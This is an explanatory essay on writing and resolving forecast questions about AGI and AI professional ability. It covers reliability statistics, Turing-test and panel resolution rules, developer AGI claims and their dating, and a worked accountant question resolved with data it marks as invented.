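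METR's note on limitations says that some critical, hard-to-verify tasks need a success rate of 98% or more before automation is worthwhile. It adds that a more capable AI may need fewer corrections but fail in more complicated ways, so each correction takes longer. Counting failures alone would not measure that extra time.

The case for weighing harm seems strong, but rare disasters make harm very hard to measure. If the AI pays a fraudster $400,000 once in every 10,000 invoices, the average loss is $40 per invoice, far more than the loss from all other errors combined. A test on 1,000 invoices would have about a 90% chance of missing the problem. People would also dispute the price assigned to each error, and a judge would have to settle those disputes years after the question writer set the prices.

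A workable compromise for a question about ability is to require the AI to match the professionals' error rate and to limit how often it makes a short list of disqualifying errors, such as paying an unverified account. The test should include situations where both the AI and the professionals could easily make those errors, like an invoice from a familiar supplier with new bank details. The limit should be a rate that the human baseline also meets, since one mistake shouldn't disqualify an AI or a profession. A question about replacing staff should compare total costs, including review and correction for both the AI and the staff.

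One argument for holding AI to a stricter standard than people is that a single AI's mistake can affect many firms at once. If 1,000 firms each employ their own accountant, one accountant's misreading of a new tax rule affects one firm, but if they all use the same AI, its misreading could affect all of them in the same week. This matters for a question about whether regulators or insurers will accept AI accountants, but not for one about whether an AI can do the job, since its work for each firm would be no worse than a human accountant's.

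### How many trials it takes

If an AI's true success rate is p, the chance that it succeeds n times in a row is pⁿ. To show a success rate of at least 90%, a tester needs enough trials that an AI just below 90% would very probably fail at least once. Since 0.9²⁹ is 4.7%, 29 successes in a row show at least 90% reliability at 95% confidence. Higher reliability thresholds require many more trials.

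| Reliability to show, at 95% confidence | Trials with no failures | Trials with one failure allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |

An AI needs to be much better than the standard to be likely to pass such a test. One with a true success rate of 95% would get through 29 trials without a failure only 23% of the time, and even one with a rate of 99% would fail one test in four. If the writer wants an AI that is only slightly above the standard to have a fair chance of passing, the test needs many more trials and must allow more failures.

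The choice of tasks for the trials also matters. Repeating one tax return 29 times shows only whether the AI can do that return. Twenty-nine different returns, drawn at random from a firm's work, show its average performance on the firm's returns, but it might still fail every time on one rare type. To test both average performance and consistency on each task, the question writer could require several runs on each of many tasks.

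With hundreds of trials, even a few errors in the test can make a perfect AI fail. If the answer key is wrong for one item in 200, a perfect AI has only a 22% chance of passing all 299. A reviewer should check the item before counting a failure, and should apply the same check to successes so that corrections don't all go in the AI's favour.

For most forecast questions, 90% is about the highest reliability worth specifying. Testing for it takes a few dozen trials, which is practical for a professional task that lasts several hours. A 99% standard makes sense for short tasks with clear answers, such as classifying invoices. For six-hour jobs, the 299 trials it requires would take human professionals almost 1,800 hours per occupation.

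### "Every occupation"

As in the earlier example with 400 occupations, testing errors add up when an AI has to qualify in every occupation. With 500 occupations and the same 1% chance of error in each test, a fully qualified AI would pass every test only 0.7% of the time.

The remedies differ in how many weak AIs they let through. The table compares an AI that qualifies in all 500 occupations with one that is useless in five of them. It assumes that the tests always detect a useless AI and that both AIs score 95% on average in the occupations they can do.

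| Rule | Fully qualified AI passes | AI useless in five occupations passes |
|---|---|---|
| All 500, one test each | 0.7% | 0% |
| All 500, with one retest after a failure | 95% | 0% |
| At least 490 of 500, one test each | 99% | 62% |
| Average score of at least 90% | Almost certainly | Almost certainly |
| All of 59 occupations picked at random, with one retest | 99% | 53% |

An average is the worst of these options for a question about breadth. An AI that scored 95% in 475 occupations and zero in the other 25 would average just over 90%, so it could pass a 90% threshold even if it couldn't do the work of a lawyer, nurse manager or air traffic planner.

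Retesting solves most of the problem and keeps the word "every" in the definition. It works only if the second test has new tasks and new graders, since a corrupted file would make the AI fail twice. It also gives weak AIs another chance to pass. If each test has a 10% chance of wrongly passing an unqualified AI, allowing a retest raises that chance to 19%.

Allowing ten failures suits a question about the labour market, where a few small occupations would make little difference. The writer may want to count workers instead of occupations, so that failing at a job with 2 million workers matters more than failing at one with 2,000. The writer should state the allowance explicitly, because otherwise forecasters will have to guess how strictly the judge will interpret "every".

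Random sampling is the only affordable option if the tests use human professionals. If the AI passes in all 59 sampled occupations, we can be 95% confident that it would pass in at least 95% of the 500, by the same arithmetic as for trials. Someone independent must draw the sample after the developer has submitted the AI, or the developer could prepare for only those 59.

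## Who decides, on what evidence and as of what date

A question with an exact task list and reliability threshold can still stay open for years if nobody is responsible for checking whether an AI has met them. The question needs someone to produce the evidence, someone to rule on it, and a date for the ruling. AGI questions rely on four main methods for this.

| Method | Question that uses it | Main advantage | Main weakness |
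|---|---|---|---|
| A test that somebody runs | Matthew Barnett's Turing-test question | Outsiders can check the result | Somebody has to organise and pay for it |
| A credible statement by the developer | Metaculus 3479 | Fast and cheap | The developer gains from a yes |
| A ruling by administrators or named experts | Metaculus 3479, if people dispute the result | Can handle cases the wording didn't foresee | Depends on the views of a few people |
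| A vote by a panel | LEAP's AGI question | Works for definitions that nobody could test | Records opinions, which may be wrong |

### A Turing test with a numerical pass mark

Barnett, an AI forecaster, wrote the Metaculus question *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) to replace a definition he considered out of date. The test must last at least two hours. The judges and the human participants must all be experts on how AI systems fail and must all try to make the AI lose. The AI passes if at least half the judges rate it as more human than at least a fifth of the human participants.

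With five human participants, a fifth of them is one person, so the AI only has to avoid last place with half of the judges. If the judges couldn't tell it from a person and ranked all six at random, each would put it last one time in six. The rule allows half of them to put it last, so an AI that judges can spot much more often than chance may still pass. The rule is much stricter with a single human participant, because the AI then has to beat that person. Even a perfect imitation would do so with only half of the judges on average, which is the pass mark.

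The wording also sets no minimum number of judges. Suppose only 40% of qualified judges would rate the AI above one of the five people, so it ought to fail. In a test with ten judges, there is still a 37% chance that at least five rate it higher, which is enough for it to pass. If three teams each run such a test, there is a 75% chance that the AI passes at least one, and a single pass resolves the question. With 100 judges, the chance of passing one test falls to about 3%. A question writer who borrows this rule should set the number of judges and human participants, and count only tests announced in advance.

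Metaculus administrators decide whether a test was well designed and try to exclude tests that involved cheating or conflicts of interest. This takes judgement, but people can agree more easily on whether a test followed its rules than on whether a machine is intelligent.

The conditions exclude most of the Turing tests that make the news. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* describes a 2025 experiment in which people talked to a person and to GPT-4.5 for five minutes, then guessed which was human. No result from a five-minute conversation could resolve Barnett's question. The question was still open in October 2025, when 175 people had made forecasts and the median date was May 2029.

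### When nobody runs the test

Question 3479 requires a Turing test "of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize". The Loebner contest last ran in 2019, in a changed format without the usual judges. In September 2021, Metaculus opened *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI*, and its five forecasters gave a median forecast of July 2031. Metaculus resolved the question as "Ambiguous" a month later, presumably because no contest remained to award the medal.

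Question 3479 avoids this problem because the words "of the type" allow anyone to run a similar test. But they don't specify which version of the contest to copy. According to *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*, the organisers of the first Loebner contest thought no program had a chance of passing Turing's original test, so they adjusted its structure and scoring. They found their ten judges through a newspaper advertisement and chose people with no special expertise in computer science. An AI that fooled judges like these could still fail badly with Barnett's experts.

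If a question resolves yes only when an AI passes a test, forecasters also have to predict whether anyone will run the test. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance that a capable enough AI will exist by 2030, and a 50% chance that someone will test it by then if it exists. Her forecast should be 30%. A reader who takes that as her probability that such an AI will exist would underestimate it by half.

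Cancelling the question if nobody runs the test distorts the forecast upward. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance that AI will be good enough to pass. She puts the chance of a test at 50% if it is good enough and 10% if it isn't. The overall chance of a test is then 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 34%, and the chance that the AI passes, given that there is a test, is 0.30/0.34 = 88%. She should forecast 88% rather than 60%, because developers mostly volunteer for tests they expect to pass.

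The best remedy is to arrange the test when the question opens, with a named organiser, a yearly schedule and dedicated funding. If that isn't possible, the criteria should specify who will estimate the result in case nobody has run the test by the deadline.

A forecast question that uses a benchmark also needs a rule for what happens if the owner retires it. If the owner stops maintaining the benchmark, a judge can use the last published version. If the owner withdraws it because its answer key has errors, the judge should use a corrected version, but the old threshold only makes sense if somebody has also tested people on the corrected items. If no version is usable, named judges could choose the closest replacement within a fixed period, say 90 days. They should choose before seeing how the leading models score on it.

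### Taking the developer's word

Question 3479 allows a "confident credible statement by its developers" that an existing system can meet the criteria. Accepting such a statement avoids having to find someone to run a test. Developers also know things that outsiders don't, such as what was in the training data.

In September 2026 several people claimed that AGI had arrived. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and its president, Greg Brockman, called the release the start of "the AGI era". In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." On 6 September Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived".

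Huang had a commercial interest in the claim. The Next Web (2026) points out that OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips, and that Huang was replying to the head of the company that built the data centre. The AI critic Gary Marcus responded that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions" (quoted in Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*).

The AGI Society also found that neither man had specified a test. It compared Astra's published results with tests and frameworks that researchers have proposed for general intelligence, and some of the evidence was strong. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and Astra solved 96% of ARC-AGI-3's levels in fewer actions than the median human tester. It had plenty of room for improvement on other tests, scoring 72.6% on OSWorld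 2.0, which tests computer use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench.

The comparison had evidence only from earlier GPT models for the Turing test and the Lovelace Test, which requires a machine to produce something its designers can't explain. Nobody had directly evaluated Astra on several other proposed measures. The comparison also includes a list of ten tasks by Marcus and Miles Brundage, who proposed that doing eight of them would be strong evidence of an AI's generality.

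The comparison shows that a judge would have had to choose a definition before confirming Brockman and Huang's claim from the published evidence. It doesn't refute the claim, because a missing result isn't a failure. According to Information Age, ARC Prize said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI, and the AI researcher Toby Walsh said there will probably never be a single test for AGI.

Brockman's remark can't resolve question 3479 either. He speaks for a developer, but he gave an opinion about AGI without claiming that Astra could pass the question's four tests. Question writers who accept developers' statements should likewise require those statements to address the criteria themselves.

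A question about whether a company has announced AGI is easier to judge, but it measures what companies say. Metaculus' *Will a major AI lab claim in 2025 that they have developed AGI?* resolved no. The same question about 2026 would be harder to judge, because "for me personally" could be one employee's view or the company's claim. The criteria could avoid this by requiring the company to publish a written statement that names the system and calls it AGI.

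If a question is about ability, a developer's statement should be checked before the question resolves. The developer could name the system, state that it meets each criterion and publish the transcripts. Outsiders could then have 90 days to challenge the claim. A company that has built AGI can probably afford this, though a small company might find it expensive.

### Rulings by a few people

Disputes over question 3479 go to its author and two AI experts he chooses, so his view prevails unless both experts disagree with him. If each expert independently agrees with him 70% of the time, his view prevails 91% of the time (1 − 0.3²). He must choose them "in good faith", but even an honest author will tend to pick people whose judgement he respects, and they may well think as he does. A better rule would have someone else choose all three judges and publish their names before any dispute arises.

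The judges also have to be available when the question resolves. The question opened in 2020, and Metaculus lists its closing date as 1 January 2200. Barnett's question leaves the decision to whoever is administering Metaculus at the time, which avoids this problem only if Metaculus still exists. Anyone writing a question that runs for more than about ten years should specify who would replace a judge.

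OpenAI and Microsoft once planned to have an expert panel decide whether OpenAI had reached AGI. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI since 2019, and their agreement gave it commercial rights only to technology developed before AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) collects the clause's successive versions and cites a 2024 press report that a later agreement defined AGI as systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits. Before the panel was planned, OpenAI alone could decide whether it had reached AGI, and Fortune (2025) says Microsoft reportedly worried that it would declare AGI prematurely.

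Under a new agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft on 28 October 2025, an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. The companies' revenue-sharing arrangement would last until the panel verified AGI, and Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or through 2030, whichever came first (OpenAI, 2025). The announcement named no panelists and gave no definition or test of AGI.

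An outside panel made sense because the two companies had opposing interests in whether AGI had been built. But the panel's job was only to verify a declaration, so OpenAI could have prevented a review by building AGI and not declaring it. To avoid this, forecast questions should let anyone submit evidence to the judges.

The panel soon lost this role. On 27 April 2026 the companies amended the agreement so that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products runs through 2032 and is no longer exclusive. The announcement (Microsoft, 2026; OpenAI, 2026) mentions neither AGI nor the panel.

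Press accounts differ on what this means. Exame (2026), a Brazilian business magazine, reports that the panel no longer exists. HotHardware described the panel in June 2026, and then covered the April amendment without mentioning any change to it. Willison infers from the wording about technology progress that the AGI clause no longer applies. The companies' text supports most of that inference, since the payments and the licence now follow fixed dates. But it doesn't mention the rights to research methods, so a verdict on AGI might still affect those.

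A contract can replace a condition about AGI with a fixed date because the two sides mainly need to know when payments and licences end. A forecast question about AGI can't make that substitution, so it still needs a judge.

### A vote by a panel

Nobody could run the thousands of comparisons that LEAP's definition of AGI requires, so the Forecasting Research Institute uses panel resolution, which means settling a question by asking a named group of people what has happened. It asks for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panelists will agree that AGI exists, and for the year in which this would happen.

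A related LEAP question from 2025 drew criticism. It described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to the end of 2030, then asked "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario as the best match. The experts' average answer for rapid progress was 23%, and the institute reported this as a 23% chance that the scenario would happen.

Bouchard (November 2025) objected in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. Someone who predicts that 30% of the panel will choose the slow scenario should answer 30%, whether they are 51% or 99% sure of that prediction. Similarly, a forecast that a candidate will get 55% of the vote doesn't mean that the candidate has a 55% chance of winning.

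Bouchard also gives the example of asking what percentage of volcanologists in 2050 will say that a certain volcano has erupted. The true answer will be close to 0% or 100%, so it isn't obvious what somebody who thinks an eruption is 51% likely should answer.

The blogger titotal showed how much the possible answers can differ. Suppose a forecaster gives rapid progress a 23% chance. She thinks the panel's most common choice has a 90% chance of being "rapid" if progress is rapid, and a 20% chance if it isn't. Her probability that the panel picks "rapid" is then 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2 = 36%.

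Now suppose she expects 90% of panelists to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid and 20% if it isn't. The institute scored her by squared error, so her best prediction of the share is the probability-weighted average, which is again 36%. If it had used absolute error, her best prediction would be 20%, the more likely of the two outcomes.

| What the question asks | Her best answer |
|---|---|
| The chance that progress will be rapid | 23% |
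| The chance that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice | 36% |
| The share of the panel that will choose "rapid", scored by squared error | 36% |
| The same share, scored by absolute error | 20% |

Conversely, a forecaster with the same opinion of the panel who answered 23% under squared error would be giving rapid progress only about a 4% chance. But many panelists probably didn't reason this way. One superforecaster, David Mathers, said he had misread the question, and titotal suspects that others simply gave their own probability of rapid progress. It is therefore impossible to tell which question panelists were answering when they produced the 23% figure.

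The institute's researchers defended the design. They want to check the panel's accuracy later, but a direct question about progress would have no agreed answer if people in 2030 disagreed about which scenario came true. One of the report's authors added that the method is established and is called intersubjective resolution. Ezra Karger, another researcher at the institute, gave the example of a stubborn panelist who will choose "rapid" whatever happens. Asking him to predict his colleagues' choices separates his own view from the panel's, and the institute can reward him for accuracy. Karger also argued that the problem doesn't greatly affect the report's main findings, and titotal agreed that it doesn't invalidate the rest of the report.

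By 2 December 2025 the institute had corrected its wording. The report now says that the average expert thinks 23% of LEAP panelists will choose the rapid scenario. That sentence is accurate, but we still don't know what probabilities the panelists had in mind. titotal recommends asking directly for the probability of each scenario, then adding a question about the panel's choice that the institute can score. This seems right, because it adds only one question and shows how much of a forecast is about the panel rather than the scenarios.

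The objection about vote shares doesn't apply to LEAP's AGI question, because experts there forecast the probability that more than half the panel will agree that AGI has arrived, which has a clear yes or no outcome. But titotal's other point, that the chance of a vote can differ from the chance of the event, still applies. The median expert gives an 80% chance that a majority will agree before 2100. An expert with that forecast who thought the panel had a 90% chance of recognising AGI if it arrived, and a 20% chance of wrongly declaring it if it didn't, would be giving AGI itself a probability of about 86%.

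The difference between AGI existing and the panel declaring that it exists matters more for unlikely events. Suppose someone thinks AGI has a 5% chance of existing by 2030, and that the panel has a 5% chance of declaring it by mistake if it doesn't exist. Even if the panel recognises AGI 90% of the time, the total chance of a yes vote is about 9%, and about half of that comes from false alarms.

The institute also needs to settle who will vote. It launched LEAP as a three-year project with monthly surveys through 2028, but the AGI question runs until 2100, and few of today's panelists will be available by then. LEAP surveys more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public, so the public could outvote the other two groups if its votes count towards the majority. The institute's post doesn't specify whether they do.

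A narrow majority could also depend on who happens to answer. With 360 voters, the standard error near an even split is about 2.6 percentage points, so 51% in one survey could easily be 49% in the next. Requiring a majority in two consecutive surveys would reduce this risk.

### Why agreement gets harder near the target

The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving has argued that disagreement over a definition grows as the target gets nearer. While AI is far from meeting any definition of AGI, people who hold different definitions agree that AGI hasn't arrived. Their differences start to matter when AI meets some definitions but not others.

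Suppose that 100 panelists each have a private threshold for AGI, and that these thresholds are spread evenly between 70% and 100% of professional tasks. When AI can do 50% of the tasks, all the panelists say it is not AGI. When it can do 85%, they split evenly. If AI improves by three percentage points a year, the panel stays divided for ten years. The question resolves midway through that period if the rule requires half the panel to say yes, and two and a half years later if it requires three-quarters.

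LEAP's scenarios have already produced this kind of disagreement among people who read the same description and had the same AI systems available to them. In the slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and robots can load a dishwasher in some homes. Bouchard considered this nearly AGI, or AGI itself. One of the report's authors said that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened.

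Irving's point is a good reason to settle borderline cases when the question opens, while few people know which ruling would benefit them. It also counts against vague definitions that rely on a panel to interpret them later. LEAP's 90% threshold gives panelists less room to apply their own definitions, as long as the institute shows them the full wording when they vote.

### Which date counts

An AI may have an ability months before anyone announces it, and judges may need another year to agree. Suppose a developer finishes a system in March 2029 and describes it publicly in October. Independent researchers publish a successful test in June 2030, and most of a panel agrees in April 2031 that the system has the ability.

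| Date that counts | Question that uses it | Date in the example | "By the end of 2029?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the ability existed | Manifold's *AGI When?* | March 2029 | Yes |
| When somebody first described it publicly | Metaculus 3479 | October 2029 | Yes |
| When somebody published a successful test | Barnett's question | June 2030 | No |
| When the panel agreed | LEAP | April 2031 | No |

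A forecaster who gave a 70% chance of AGI by the end of 2029 gets a Brier score of 0.09 if the question resolves yes and 0.49 if it resolves no (lower is better), so her score can depend entirely on the dating rule.

Manifold's *AGI When?* resolves to the year in which a system exists that could pass a demanding Turing test. That date is closest to what most people want to know, but outsiders can't see when a developer's private system gained an ability. Later evidence can also show that the date was earlier than first thought. When OpenAI found better settings for GPT‑5.6 Sol, the same model's score on ARC-AGI-3's public games almost tripled. If a better harness in 2031 shows that a model from 2028 already met the criteria, a question that resolved no for 2028 was resolved incorrectly.

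Using the date of an announcement gives the developer control over the date, since a company can issue a press release early, before a share sale, or delay it while regulators are watching. It also requires a rule for repeated claims. According to TechSpot (2026), Huang had declared AGI before his September post, and Fortune (2026) covered an earlier claim in March, months before Astra's release. A question that uses the date of "the first claim that AGI exists" could resolve on a claim that the question's author considers absurd.

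The date of a panel's vote is easy to verify but adds a delay unrelated to AI. If the panel votes once a year, the delay could be almost a year even when everyone agrees. Forecasts of the vote, such as LEAP's 2050, will therefore tend to be later than forecasts of when AI gains the ability.

Question 3479 resolves as of the date of the first public description. This rule is the best for most purposes, because judges can take as long as they need without changing the date. Metaculus doesn't score forecasts made after the resolution date, so in the example, somebody who raised her forecast to 99% after reading the October announcement would gain nothing, even if the judges took until 2031 to rule.

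The rule still needs a deadline for evidence. A question about the end of 2029 could accept tests published until the end of 2030 if they use a system the public knew about in 2029 and a harness that was available then. The judge would resolve the question on 1 January 2031 and would not change the answer if someone later found a way to get better results from the old model.

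## A worked example: writing and resolving a question for one occupation

A forecast question about accountants might start as the sentence "AI will be as good as a professional accountant by 2030". Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* recommend checking such a sentence with the clairvoyance test, which they credit to the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock. The sentence passes if someone who could see the future could say definitively whether the event had happened.

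The person resolving this question couldn't settle it from the wording alone. She might see an AI that prepares monthly accounts faster than anyone but overlooks a promise the sales director made to a customer, and she would have to decide whether that is "as good". "Accountant" could mean an auditor, a tax adviser or a management accountant, and "by 2030" could mean the first or the last day of that year.

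### Three real questions about one occupation

Manifold's *Will there be entry-level AI coders by 2026?* had similar gaps when it opened. It described an AI that takes coding tasks in plain language and does everything a new graduate would: edit the code, write tests, submit the work and discuss it with managers. The creator resolved the question as "no" on 6 January 2026, saying that it wasn't useful to give Anthropic's Claude Code a junior developer's workload and then just review the results.

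A trader called AdamK objected that the criteria didn't include usefulness to the creator, and that Claude Code with the Claude Opus 4.5 model fitted the description. The creator replied that the question was meant to require being indifferent between the AI and a new coder, that traders had almost four years to ask about it, and that the market price was consistent with the ruling. The price is weak support for the ruling, because traders were betting partly on what the creator would decide.

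Another trader, Isaac King, had spent over $200 trying to get Claude to complete a project that he thought anyone worth hiring could do easily. AdamK asked what share of 2019's computer science graduates would have completed it in 80 hours, and called 80% a very generous upper bound. Nobody had given the project to any graduates, so neither could show he was right.

Manifold's *Will the first AI model that saturates Humanity's Last Exam be employable* is more concrete. The AI must be good enough to replace a software engineer at one named company, ZeroPath, or let the company do the same work with "fewer people", and the creator lists sample tasks. But the creator didn't define "fewer people" until 20 traders had bet, first setting it at 60% of the team and then changing it to 80% when a trader, AdamK, complained. In a team of ten, the AI would have had to replace four engineers under the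 60% rule and two under the 80% rule. Another trader pointed out that saving an engineer's worth of work isn't the same as being an engineer. For example, driving to the office instead of walking saves a team of eight more than eight hours a day, but a car can't do an engineer's job.

Manifold's *Will some U.S. accountants be negatively affected financially due to AI*, with a deadline at the end of 2025, requires three articles from reputable news organisations. Traders offered reports of job cuts at the software company Intuit and the accounting firm PwC, but one of the articles said AI was not the whole reason for PwC's cuts. Firms can cut jobs without having a capable AI, or keep jobs after buying one, so this question does not measure AI's ability.

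### Six clauses for the accountant question

The draft question below is about professional ability, so it compares the AI with newcomers who get the same documents. It uses the work of one fictional furniture group, large enough to employ 20 management accountants. A well-funded organiser would use several companies, because one company's books can't represent the whole occupation.

The tasks come first:

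> The organiser draws 60 pieces of work at random from the test company's 2026 timesheets for management accountants, so that every hour worked has the same chance of selection. Physical work does not count. If the law requires a person to sign the work, everything except the signature counts. The organiser keeps the tasks secret until the test.

Fixing the year keeps the target the same while the job changes, as in Manifold's *AI for AI 2*, which covers the technical part of a senior machine-learning engineer's job in 2024. The random draw stops anyone from choosing 60 tasks that suit an AI. Practitioners complain in *Can AI Replace Accountants?*, an article from the New York accountants' society NYSSCPA, that AI cannot yet take accountability for mistakes. The rule on signatures deals with this complaint, which may stay true however good AI becomes at the work.

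Next comes the human reference:

> On each task, the AI must score higher than the second-best of 20 professionals. The organiser picks them at random from applicants who have at least four years' experience in management accounting and have never worked for the test company. The organiser pays them more for better work.

The second-best of 20 people ranks at about the 90th percentile on average, so the clause sets a high standard. It also prevents a developer from claiming success after beating two or three unmotivated volunteers.

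The AI and the professionals then need fair conditions:

> Both sides may use the internet and their normal software, but the professionals may not use generative AI. The AI works without human help and meets the same deadline as the professionals. Its cost, including failed attempts, may be up to five times their average pay for the task in 2026, adjusted for inflation.

An employer would compare an AI with a professional under roughly these conditions, except that the ban on AI keeps the human standard from rising every year. The cost cap excludes a system that nobody could afford to use. A Manifold question about AGI excludes an AI that is both slower and more expensive than a person, but its creator hadn't decided how much cheaper a slow AI must be to count.

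In its approval checklist for moderators, Metaculus recommends inflation-adjusted prices for questions that run ten years or more. The adjustment matters even for this shorter question. If a task takes two hours at $60 an hour, the cap is $600, and four years of 3% annual inflation would raise it to $675.

The fourth clause covers knowledge of the employer:

> Both sides get the test company's accounts, contracts, emails and policies, and may ask the same simulated finance director for facts. Neither side gets a summary of what matters.

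Accountants who supervise AI still need "critical thinking and institutional knowledge to know when to trust the output", the researcher Gallemore says in UNC Kenan-Flagler's *AI and the accounting profession* (2026). The tester leaves out the summary to avoid doing part of the job for either the AI or the accountant.

Success and reliability go together:

> Three of the test company's finance managers score each piece of work out of 100 without knowing who produced it, and the average is its final score. Work scores zero if it includes a payment to an unverified account or if the AI cheated. The AI does all 60 tasks five times, and its runs are ranked by the number of tasks it won. It meets the standard if it beats the second-best professional on at least 54 tasks in the middle run.

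A whole number prevents arguments about rounding. If the clause used the average of five runs and a 90% threshold, an average of 53.8 tasks would be 89.7%, and some judges would round it up. The *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* of GJ Open, a public forecasting site, rules out rounding at thresholds. Using the middle run also keeps the developer from submitting only the best of five.

The last clause names the judge and the dates:

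> In spring 2031, a professional body with no financial interest in any AI developer tests one system. Among the systems that any business could buy at 23:59 UTC on December 31, 2030, it chooses the one that does best on separate practice tasks. The question resolves on the result the body publishes by June 30, 2031, regardless of later corrections. If the body publishes no result by then, three accountants named on this page publish a verdict by September 30, 2031.

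Testing a single system matters because ten weaker systems would have ten chances to pass by luck. The question needs an exact time because platforms interpret dates differently. On GJ Open, for instance, "before 31 December 2015" included the 31st, up to the last second of the day in Pacific Time.

The backup judges can resolve the question if its named source is missing. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* (Gil, 2021) describes a market on whether North Korea would launch a missile. North Korea launched one, but the market resolved no because the rules required confirmation from the US Department of Defense, which never came. Gil calls a question "misaligned" when its wording differs from its intent, as it did here, and "ambiguous" when the wording itself is unclear.

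A missing data source can make a question impossible to resolve. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026), an expert resolved 100 questions written by an AI system. Three had to be annulled, all because the data source was unavailable. The paper puts Metaculus's historical annulment rate at about 8%.

### Checking the draft against the platforms' guidance

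Metaculus normally rejects questions that would take its administrators more than about 15 minutes to resolve. (The expert in the study by Bosse and colleagues took 13 minutes on average.) The accountant test takes thousands of hours of work, but the administrator only has to read one published number.

The guidelines also say that authors shouldn't have the authority to resolve their own questions. Metaculus question 3479 would break that rule today, because disputes go to its author and two experts he chooses. In the accountant draft, Metaculus makes the ruling and an outside body provides the evidence, which the approval checklist allows.

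The title needs as much care as the clauses. *How are markets clarified* explains that on Polymarket the title describes the market but the rules determine how it resolves. Many people read only the title, however, and under the Metaculus checklist, moderators check that the title claims no more and no less than the criteria. On one Manifold market about AI and white-collar workers, a trader noticed that the title could mean any task rather than every task, and the creator rewrote it. "Will AI be as good as a professional accountant?" would claim more than the draft's criteria. "Will an AI beat top newcomers on at least 54 of 60 management accounting tasks?" is clumsier but accurate.

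GJ Open defends its looser questions by arguing that one or two well-defined scenarios may leave out other important ways an event could unfold. For example, companies might redesign their bookkeeping so that most of the 60 tasks disappear, and AI could then replace many accountants without taking the test.

This objection is fair, but loosening the wording would bring back the dispute over the AI coders. A better approach, suggested by Gil, is to ask several exact questions about the same concern. The accountant question could be paired with one about how many management accountants are employed.

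### Resolving the question with invented data

All the results in this example are invented. In 2026, the organiser has 20 newcomers do the 60 tasks from the brief alone, then gives them the company's documents and lets them revise their work. The two stages take each person 120 hours, which costs $144,000 in total at $60 an hour. For comparison, the company's own 20 management accountants also do the tasks. They all know the same books, so the term "90th percentile incumbent" makes sense for them. In 2031, the AI does five runs from the brief alone and five with the documents.

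| What the AI must beat | Runs that count | Tasks won, out of 60 | At least 90%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90th percentile newcomer, brief alone | Middle run | 50 (83%) | No |
| 90th percentile newcomer, both with documents | Middle run | 56 (93%) | Yes |
| 90th percentile newcomer, both with documents | All five | 43 (72%) | No |
| 90th percentile incumbent, AI with documents | Middle run | 38 (63%) | No |

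The draft resolves yes because 56 is more than 54. Each of the other three wordings would have resolved no, with the same AI and the same threshold of 90% of tasks.

The documents help the AI more than they help the newcomers. The incumbents set a much higher standard, so a company thinking of replacing its own accountants would care most about the 38.

The score drops from 56 tasks to 43 because the AI loses different tasks in different runs. It loses four tasks in each of the five runs with documents, and these 20 losses fall on 17 tasks, with 14 lost once and three lost twice. The AI therefore wins every task in at least three of the five runs, so the score would have been 60 out of 60 if the clause had counted tasks the AI wins in most of its runs. The same runs can give a score of 43, 56 or 60, so a criterion that says only "reliably" would leave the judge to decide which score to use.

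### Whether 56 out of 60 is enough

The 60 tasks are only a sample of the accountants' work, so another draw might have given a different score. The Wilson formula gives a 95% confidence interval for a share p measured on n tasks:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), where z = 1.96.

For 56 wins in 60 tasks, the interval runs from about 84% to 97%. The AI's true share could easily be below 90%, so the results don't establish even the one yes. The table applies three possible rules to the same results.

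| Wording | 95% interval | Yes if the measured share is at least 90% | Yes only if the whole interval is at least 90% | Yes unless the whole interval is below 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomer, brief alone | 72% to 91% | No | No | Yes |
| Newcomer, with documents | 84% to 97% | Yes | No | Yes |
| Newcomer, with documents, all five runs | 59% to 81% | No | No | No |
| Incumbent | 51% to 74% | No | No | No |

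How the draft question resolves depends on which side has the burden of proof. It resolves no if the AI's supporters must show that its true share is at least 90%, and yes if its critics must show that the share is below 90%. In the second case, the wording with the brief alone also resolves yes.

Requiring the whole interval to be at least 90% makes the question much harder than its title suggests. With 60 tasks, the AI would have to win at least 59, and an AI with a true share of 93% would do that only about 8% of the time. For a measured share of 93% to be enough, the test would need about 310 tasks, and the human baseline would cost five times as much.

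Using the measured share has the opposite weakness, because a worse AI can pass by chance. An AI with a true share of 85% would win at least 54 tasks about 18% of the time.

The measured share is still the better way to resolve a forecast question. It always gives an answer, and forecasters can allow for luck because they know the number of tasks in advance. But a yes means only that the AI won at least 54 of these 60 tasks. Anyone who cites the result as proof that AI can do 90% of the work should give the interval too. Even the interval is too narrow, because it covers only the uncertainty from the choice of tasks. A different 20 accountants would have set a slightly different standard, and other managers might have given different scores.

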